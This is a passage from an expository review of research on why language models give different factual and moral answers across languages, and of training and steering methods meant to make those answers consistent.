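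Written reasoning creates more opportunities for failure at the output stage. A model that reasons in Chinese has to convert its internal representations into Chinese at every word, and each word then becomes part of its input. If it calls the disclosure of a brother's secret "betrayal" in English and "honesty" in Chinese, the verdict may follow from that choice of word. The effect of reasoning language could therefore come partly from many small conversion failures. It could equally come from retrieval, if the model retrieves different norms in Chinese. All the layers run for each new piece of text, so an effect of reasoning language doesn't show which layers are responsible.

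Li and colleagues looked for clues in how similar the reasoning was. They compared 13,017 pairs of responses to the same Reddit story, one with English reasoning and one with Chinese. The verdicts differed in 19.3% of all pairs and in 14.5% of the quarter with the most similar reasoning. Most of the disagreement therefore remained even when the reasoning was alike, which would fit a failure in the last step from reasoning to verdict. However, the similarity score is crude. Two pieces of reasoning that list the same considerations and then favor different ones would probably count as similar. (In pairs whose final explanations were also very similar, the verdicts differed only 2.9% of the time. But the model writes the explanation to justify its verdict, so opposite verdicts almost guarantee different explanations.)

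### Reading and weighing the dilemma

Even if the final word is easy to produce, a model can still understand the dilemma differently in another language or weigh its terms differently. Both the verdicts that flipped when only the story's language changed and the regression weights are evidence of this. The weight on purity changed about twice as much with the language of the story as with the language of the reasoning on both sets of dilemmas, and the same was true of loyalty on the Chinese dilemmas. The purity result is uncertain because human and automatic scorers often disagreed about which stories involve purity.

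Some of these flips may have happened because the model was judging a slightly different story. The researchers told the translating model to adapt the text culturally where appropriate. The Chinese versions changed YouTube clips to videos on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu and a text message to a WeChat link. They also added an age of about sixty for a woman who lives with her mother and whose mother still pays her bills, which could well affect how a reader judges her. The Google Translate version, made without that instruction, produced an input-language effect of about the same size, so adaptation can't explain the whole effect.

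Misreading the question seems the most likely of the faults found in factual recall to affect moral answers too. When a dilemma contains a word with no exact equivalent in some languages, such as "duty" or "frenemy," a model can fail to recall the relevant material, much as it does when a factual question contains an unfamiliar name.

### Value concepts inside the network

If models represent moral concepts differently in each language, verdicts could diverge well before the output. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, looked for seven concepts, including fairness, deontology and harmfulness, in 16 languages and three families of models. They used pairs of texts that differ in the concept. For harmfulness, one text asks for a tutorial on making breakfast and the other for a tutorial on making a bomb. The concept vector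 at a given layer is the average difference between the two internal representations:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two texts have in common, including their language. The researchers tested a vector by checking whether it identified the right text in each of a set of new pairs. Guessing would be correct half the time. Even the smallest model was correct at least 65% of the time in every language known to be in its training data, and the largest BLOOMZ model exceeded 81% in ten of twelve languages. The middle layers gave the clearest results, as they do for facts.

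The vectors differed across languages, though. In LLaMA2, whose training text is overwhelmingly English, the English vectors stood apart from the others. That is a little surprising, because the same family of models processes facts from other languages in an English-leaning space. Part of the reason may be that Google Translate produced all the non-English texts, which could have made them resemble one another more than they resembled the English originals. The vectors may also reflect topic as much as value, since a text about breakfast and a text about bombs differ in more than harmfulness.

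Newer work has tested whether such vectors affect a model's answers. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) uses 86,400 dilemma items in six languages. Each item pairs an action that fits one of twelve Chinese social values with an action that conflicts with that value. Responses to the same dilemma differed across languages, but a value vector taken from one language could shift the model's choices in others. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* similarly reports that its value vectors moved answers to a values questionnaire in the intended direction in every language tested.

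These results resemble findings on factual questions, where models share representations across languages but still give different answers. They count against the idea that the model represents moral concepts separately for each language. They don't rule out separate opinions, because a model could represent loyalty identically in Chinese and English but give it more weight in Chinese. Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses the vector to reach its answers, because strong enough steering may change an answer through a process the model wouldn't otherwise use.

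No published study seems to have traced an answer about values through a model's layers the way researchers have traced "Ottawa." *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that probes can detect moral content in nearly all layers, and that this content becomes detectable early in pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models represent different kinds of moral concern along separable directions. Both papers describe how models organize moral content, but neither identifies where a verdict changes when the language changes.

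A tracing study would start with questions on which a model reliably gives opposite verdicts in two languages, such as English and Hindi. The logit lens may be little use here, because a verdict need not correspond to any word before the final layers. A probe trained to distinguish "wrong" from "not wrong" would be more suitable. If the probe indicates "not wrong" in the middle layers in both languages, and the Hindi answer becomes "wrong" only near the end, that would be an output-stage failure of the kind found for facts. If the two languages already differ in the middle layers, the cause must lie in reading or weighing the dilemma. The researchers would also have to copy the middle-layer activations from the English run into the Hindi run and see whether the verdict changes, because the probe could detect patterns that the model does not use.

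### Preference tuning

Labat and colleagues suggested that training for harmlessness might explain why models agreed across languages about discrimination but not about work and family duty. If so, preference tuning leads a model to give the same answer in every language on the topics it covers, while answers on other topics, including most facts, still depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Factual inconsistency therefore has no closely similar cause.

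Developers probably do much of their tuning in English, so the hypothesis requires tuning in one language to affect the others. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested this for political opinions. They first asked 15 models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the six models whose answers stayed consistent when the wording changed, they found few differences between the languages. That could mean opinions transfer between languages, or that the models hold separate opinions in each language that happen to be similar.

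To decide between these explanations, they changed the opinions of two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, using only English text. They trained the models on 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. To push a model right, they made agreement the preferred answer for right-wing statements and disagreement the preferred answer for left-wing ones. Agreement was preferred half the time, so a model couldn't succeed by learning to always agree. If a model's opinions were separate for each language, only the English answers should have moved. Instead, the answers moved by similar amounts in all five languages. The languages differed significantly only on expanding the welfare state, in the version of Llama pushed to the right.

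This is good evidence against separate political opinions in closely related, well-resourced languages, although it comes from two small models and one training language. Weeber and colleagues leave open whether the transfer depends on English being dominant or whether tuning in any of the five languages would have had the same effect.

Shifting a model's answers equally in every language makes them agree only if the shift is strong enough. A weaker shift can move the answers in two languages in the same direction and still leave them different. In this invented example, a model agrees with a statement more often in English than in Hindi, and tuning raises the log-odds of agreement equally in both languages.

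| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 30% |
| After a weak push (+0.5) | 71% | 41% |
| After a strong push (+4) | 99% | 96% |

The weak push leaves the most common answers different across languages, while the strong one makes them the same and nearly removes the gap. Heavy tuning on discrimination could therefore produce the uniform answers that Labat and colleagues found, even if it did nothing specifically to align the languages. On topics that tuning barely touched, answers would still differ as they did after pretraining.

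The push may also be weaker in languages with little training text, though most of the evidence comes from training for general ability. *CroCo* (2026) finds that preference tuning carries over between languages, and that an answer-scoring system trained only on English preferences brings gains in most of them. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in eleven languages, one at a time. Much of the improvement carried over to the other languages, but less of it reached Swahili and Telugu, where training in the language itself helped more. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes several special methods for making safe behavior transfer, which suggests that ordinary tuning does not do so reliably. It also cites an attempt to teach a model to refuse harmful requests by imitating another model, in which including ambiguous refusals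 made attacks up to 16.6 percentage points more successful.

If values transfer in the same way, answers about discrimination should agree closely between English and German and less closely between English and Swahili. An inconsistency in Swahili would then look like a proficiency penalty, even though the cause was tuning that had not fully transferred. The eight European languages that Labat and colleagues studied are poorly suited to testing this.

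Two findings complicate the hypothesis. Weeber and colleagues found that models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English, although tuning is supposed to have made answers on this topic uniform across languages. Both results could be right if tuning makes models take the same position in every language but not equally strongly. Preference tuning can also affect factual answers. *Inference-Time Steering* found that using DPO to reward the German, Spanish or Bulgarian option in English multiple-choice scenarios moved a model's English factual answers toward those it gives in that language. The shift appeared in all nine comparisons but was statistically significant in only two. The scenarios did not teach the facts tested, so tuning on cultural preferences can apparently influence which of several acceptable facts a model mentions. It would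 presumably have little effect on a question with one well-known answer.

The direct test would compare a model's answers in each language before and after tuning. Untuned models are hard to question because they tend to choose options by position. But *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* shows that probes can read their internal moral judgments, so one could measure these at several stages of training. If the hypothesis is right, preference tuning should make the judgments more similar across languages on the topics it covers, and leave differences about as large as before on work, family duty and factual questions such as when a bridge opened.

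## Whether the same repairs work on facts and values

Another way to look for a common cause is to repair a model's factual inconsistency and see whether its moral answers become consistent too. If the factual answers then agree across languages but the moral ones differ as much as before, the causes differ at least in part. If both agree, a common cause is more likely but not certain, because one repair can override two separate causes.

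If a developer had the model translate every question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back, the Hindi and English answers about the Lisbon bridge would match, and so would the verdicts on care homes. The verdicts would match whether the original Hindi one came from a misread question, opinions in Hindi training text, or something else. A narrower repair, such as adding English names to the question, reveals more about the cause, but there may be no equivalent repair for moral questions.

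If a repair reduces factual inconsistency but not moral inconsistency, the two may have different causes, or the repair may only work on questions much like those in its training data. Testing the repair on factual questions unlike its training questions helps to separate these explanations.

### How far factual repairs reach

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, propose a repair called direct consistency optimization (DCO). It needs translated questions and answer options, but nobody has to mark which answers are correct. For each question, it trains the model toward a mixture of its own answers in two languages. Ignoring translation errors, the targets for English and Hindi are

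$$P^*_E(a) \propto P_E(a)\,P_H(a)^{\beta_E} \qquad P^*_H(a) \propto P_H(a)\,P_E(a)^{\beta_H}$$

where $P(a)$ is the model's original probability of answer $a$, $P^*(a)$ is the target, and the two strengths $\beta_E$ and $\beta_H$ multiply to 1. If both strengths are 1, the targets are identical.

If the model answers 1966 in 80% of its English answers and 40% of its Hindi ones, and otherwise answers 1974, the products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for 1966 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for 1974. Normalizing them gives 1966 a target probability of 73% in both languages, so the target favors the answer from the language in which the model gives its top answer a higher probability.

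On a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge, DCO raised the consistency scores of five models by 3 to 11 points out of 100. It also raised their accuracy outside English by 0.5 to 9.6 points, which suggests that when a model's answers differ between languages, the more confident answer is usually right.

Qi and colleagues compared DCO with three other kinds of repair on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, DCO raised consistency in every case, by 6 to 20 points. A method that treats the model's English answer as correct was less reliable. It raised Qwen 2.5's consistency by 18 points on fill-in-the-blank facts but lowered it by 8 points on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers trained on one benchmark and tested on another, the gains were generally small unless the two had similar answer formats.

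Von Rad and colleagues found similar limits with PolyFact, a set of 58,807 facts in 12 languages. They compared four ways of training on its multiple-choice questions: ordinary training on the correct answers; DCO; CM-Align, which uses the model's English answers as the reference; and their own version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In their version of GRPO, the model answers each question eight times in all 12 languages. It earns a point for each correct answer, loses half a point for an answer that isn't among the options, and gets a bonus point if its answers in all 12 languages are correct.

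The table shows how often each model answered a PolyFact question correctly in all 12 languages and how well it did on a separate set of factual questions without answer options. The lower rows show the change in percentage points.

| Training | OLMo 2, right in all 12 | OLMo 2, open questions | Qwen 2.5, right in all 12 | Qwen 2.5, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 24.6% | 5.3% | 47.7% |
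| Correct answers | +0.1 | +1.3 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +4.7 | +6.3 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +11.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +0.2 | +8.4 | +2.4 | +9.4 |

DCO improved consistency on PolyFact the most but did not improve Qwen's open answers. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mainly shifts probability among answers the model can already reach, which helps little when the model has no options to choose from. Even after DCO, Qwen answered correctly in all 12 languages for only about 12% of the facts. The researchers also trained the models on translated TED talks, which should bring the languages closer together. This lowered Qwen's accuracy on open questions by 9 points in the languages used for training and by 12 points in others.

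A repair that doesn't carry over from multiple-choice to open questions about facts can't be expected to carry over to moral questions, such as those about care homes. So if DCO training on facts left a model's moral verdicts unchanged, that alone would be poor evidence that moral inconsistency has a separate cause.

### The cost of bringing languages closer

Some repairs target the model's internal representations instead of its answers. If a Korean question and its English translation have similar representations, the model should be able to use the same knowledge for both. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested whether making representations more similar also makes models worse at giving local answers when the question calls for them.

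They tested the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One test covered general academic knowledge, where the right answer is the same everywhere. The other came from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge about different countries, with questions such as what preschool children usually have as a snack. They removed the country from each question, so the model had to infer it from the language.

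They tried four methods. The first trains the model on instructions and responses translated into all the languages. The second (CLO) trains it to prefer a response in the language of the question to the same response in another language. The third (MidAlign) trains it to represent translations of a sentence more similarly at layer 24, and unrelated sentences less similarly. The fourth, steering, adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its weights.

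Like the concept vectors of Xu and colleagues, the steering vector $v$ is an average difference, in this case between the activity that English questions produce at some layer and the activity that their translations produce. Steering adds it to the activity for a new question:

$$ \tilde{h}(x) = h(x) + \gamma v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers at that layer for question $x$, and $\gamma$, which was 2 in this study, scales $v$. Adding $v$ brings the numbers for a Korean question closer to those for an English one.

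| Method | General knowledge | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| Steering toward English | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Translated instructions | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| CLO | +1.9 | −3.4 |
| MidAlign | +2.3 | −2.7 |

On average, every method improved general knowledge and reduced local knowledge. The losses varied a lot by language. CLO lowered local knowledge by 7.2 points in Arabic, where the questions were about Algeria, but by only 0.7 in Chinese. The gains in general knowledge are small, and some may not come from transfer between languages, because training on instructions could make a pretrained model better at answering test questions in any language, including English.

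Han and colleagues then tried to recover the local answers with a second vector, built from pairs of questions with and without the country's name. Adding it was meant to make the model behave as if the question had specified a place. At layer 20, where steering toward English worked best, the local vector helped only a little, raising the local score from 46.9% to 48.1% in the model trained on translated instructions. At layer 28 it raised the score to 54.5%, with almost no effect on general knowledge. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular at layer 28, so steering along one hardly moves the model along the other.

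Steering with both vectors, each at its best layer, raised the original model's scores to 59.4% on general knowledge and 55.4% on local knowledge. So the model already had many of the local answers it was failing to give. The CLO model reached only 50.9% on local knowledge with the same steering, and the researchers conclude that its training had permanently destroyed some cultural knowledge. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a different vector, layer or strength might have recovered more.

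Resck and colleagues also found localization in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They read off the answer the model favored at each layer. Answers typical of the country they had paired with the language, such as Indonesia for Indonesian, were much more common in the later layers than in earlier ones.

But the trade-off doesn't always appear. Qi and colleagues found no systematic loss of accuracy when models chose among fixed answers to questions about different regions, although accuracy sometimes fell when models wrote their own answers in languages other than English. The training questions all had the same answer everywhere, and the models represented them quite differently from culture-dependent questions. The models may have kept their local answers because the training didn't affect how they handled culture-dependent questions.

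Both kinds of question in Han and colleagues' study are factual, since the local ones just don't name the country. None of this shows how alignment affects a model's own moral judgments.

The two vectors could still help explain a moral difference between languages. Bringing Hindi closer to English in the middle layers should reduce the difference whether it comes from weak Hindi or from localization, so that repair wouldn't show which is the cause. Adding the local vector at layer 28 might show this. If the model condemns care homes in Hindi because it is localizing, the vector should make it condemn them more often, but there is no particular reason to expect this if the model has misread the Hindi. However, the vector might lead the model to report Indian opinion instead of giving its own verdict, so the test would need questions that clearly ask for one or the other.

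### The closest thing to a test on both

No published study seems to have tried the same repair on both factual and moral questions and measured agreement between languages on each. Farid and colleagues call for more attention to the languages and cultures represented in training data, but they don't report testing any change to that data.

The nearest case is *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, which describes attempts to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions the way it answers them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Steering vectors were built from facts on which the model's answers differed between languages, and an adapter, a small set of extra weights, was trained on the same facts. In the setting with the clearest results, steering cut the distance between the English and German answer distributions from 0.52 to 0.44, and the adapter cut it to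 0.46. For Bulgarian, both cut it from 0.58 to 0.50.

The study then tested whether this changed the model's choices in 150 everyday scenarios written in English. Each scenario had one option typical of the target culture and another typical of English-speaking countries. The unmodified model chose the target culture's option 32.7% of the time. The adapter left that figure unchanged, and steering raised it to 33.3%, a difference of one scenario. Instructing the model to answer as someone from that culture raised it to 86%.

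The steering that partly worked on facts did nothing for preferences. This is only limited evidence of different causes, because the steering didn't reliably help with other facts either. In one Bulgarian setting, it made answers worse on 182 ordinary subjects and better on only 36. The scenarios are also more about customs than morals, and because they were all in English, they can't show whether any inconsistency between languages went away. The instruction's success shows less than it seems to, since telling the model to take a German perspective comes close to telling it which option to pick.

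A proper test would be to train a model to accept or reject factual statements consistently across languages, then test it on new factual statements and on moral statements in the same form. Suppose that disagreement between languages starts at 30% for both, and falls to 15% on the new factual statements but only to 28% on the moral ones. Because the repair carried over to new facts, its failure on the moral statements would be good evidence that moral inconsistency has a separate cause. If disagreement on the new facts barely fell, the moral result would be very weak evidence of one.

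### Training for consensus on cultural questions

Resck and colleagues tried to make models consistent on cultural questions that have no single right answer. Their method, C-3PO, works in three steps.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question about everyday life in eight languages. The question doesn't mention a country.
2. The option that the most languages chose becomes the consensus, as long as at least two languages chose it and no other option tied with it.
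3. Preference tuning rewards the consensus option in all eight languages. In a language that disagreed, the model learns to prefer it to its own earlier answer. In a language that already agreed, it learns to prefer it to a random other option.

No language serves as the reference. The researchers left out some questions so that languages that often disagree with the consensus wouldn't dominate the training. The consensus answer doesn't need a majority, so with four options it can win with three votes while the others get two, two and one.

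To score agreement, they adapted the chance-corrected κ so that every unreadable answer counts as its own category and can't match anything. Suppose a model asked for the most popular sport answers "football" in five languages and "baseball" in three. Then 13 of the 28 pairs of languages agree, or 46%. If one of the three "baseball" answers is unreadable instead, agreement falls to 11 of 28, or 39%. Dropping that answer would give 11 of 21, or 52%, so the failure would make the model look more consistent. Because κ corrects for chance, a model that always picks the same option scores zero.

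| Model | κ before | κ after | Follows stated nationality, before | After | Local knowledge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.405 | 42.4% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.484 | 49.9% | 43.1% | 69.8% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.658 | 58.4% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 71.1% |

Consistency rose in all three models, and in nearly all comparisons when the models answered without options. The training also made Llama follow the user's stated nationality less often and lose local knowledge, but a softer version of the consensus rule reversed most of both losses. The training didn't noticeably shift the models toward any one country's answers.

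Resck and colleagues define the problem with the user's persona held fixed, because otherwise they couldn't call a change of answer a fault. If a prompt says that the user is British, asking in Spanish gives the model no reason to switch from British customs to Spanish ones. When the prompt doesn't describe the user, adapting to the language may be right, and the researchers say their findings don't argue for consistency in such cases. But their training questions apparently don't describe the user, so the method teaches models to answer consistently across languages where the researchers say adaptation is often appropriate. This may help explain what Llama lost.

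Consistent answers also don't necessarily fit the persona. A model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages is perfectly consistent, so the researchers measured consistency and fit to the persona separately.

### Whether consensus corrects an error or imposes a view

Stating a persona helps much less with moral questions, because people in the same country disagree about them. A user asking about a care home for her parent should arguably still get the same verdict in every language, since their situation doesn't change with the language, but it is hard to decide which verdict that should be.

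DCO would settle the disagreement by confidence. If 80% of a model's English answers and 40% of its Hindi answers are "not wrong", the target is 73% "not wrong" in both languages, just as with 1966 and the bridge. Confidence is a reasonable guide to the bridge's date because it is usually higher for dates that appear in many reliable training texts, and anyone can check the date. Confidence in a moral verdict may only reflect how much English text was in the training data, or how strongly preference tuning pushed the model towards that verdict.

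The developer can also change which answer the model ends up preferring. With a strength of 4 for English and ¼ for Hindi, the same starting answers lead to a slight preference for "wrong" in both languages. Under either setting, the model ranks the answers the same way in both languages, so a consistency score based on rankings would not reveal that the developer had chosen the verdict.

A vote between languages avoids deciding in advance which language is right, but the result depends on which languages are included. In Labat and colleagues' survey, Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in seven European languages that people need a job to develop their talents, and disagreed in the eighth. Consensus training would change the eighth answer to match the others. This would correct an error if a clumsy translation caused the disagreement, but if the answer reflected what people write in that language,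 it would remove their view from the model. The method treats both cases the same way. A vote among eight Asian languages might also have gone the other way.

A moral realist could reply that agreement between languages is evidence about morality, just as it is about non-moral facts. That is reasonable if the writers in each language are right more often than wrong and reached their views fairly independently. But a model's answers in eight languages come from one network, often trained heavily on English, so eight matching answers may be little more evidence than one.

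Resck and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use consistency training to impose one culture's answers on every language. They recommend the training only where a persona makes clear which culture's answer is expected, and they want developers to check which countries' answers the model favors before releasing it.

Some moral inconsistencies involve errors on anyone's view, such as the Arabic verdict about the exhausted trainer that contradicted the model's own reasoning. Developers can fix these without deciding what is right, by correcting translations and training the model to check its verdict against its reasons. Where disagreements remain, a model could also be consistent by setting out both views in every language, but training on yes-or-no answers can't teach it to do that.
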